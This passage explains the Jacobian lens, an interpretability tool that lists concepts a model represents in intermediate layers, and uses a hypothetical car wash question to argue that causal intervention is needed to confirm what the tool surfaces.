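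One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. Applied to the car wash question, it might list words about moving the car before the model answers. Those words would be worth investigating, but they could also appear because the question mentions a car. Researchers would still have to change the internal state those words correspond to and see whether the model stops recommending driving.
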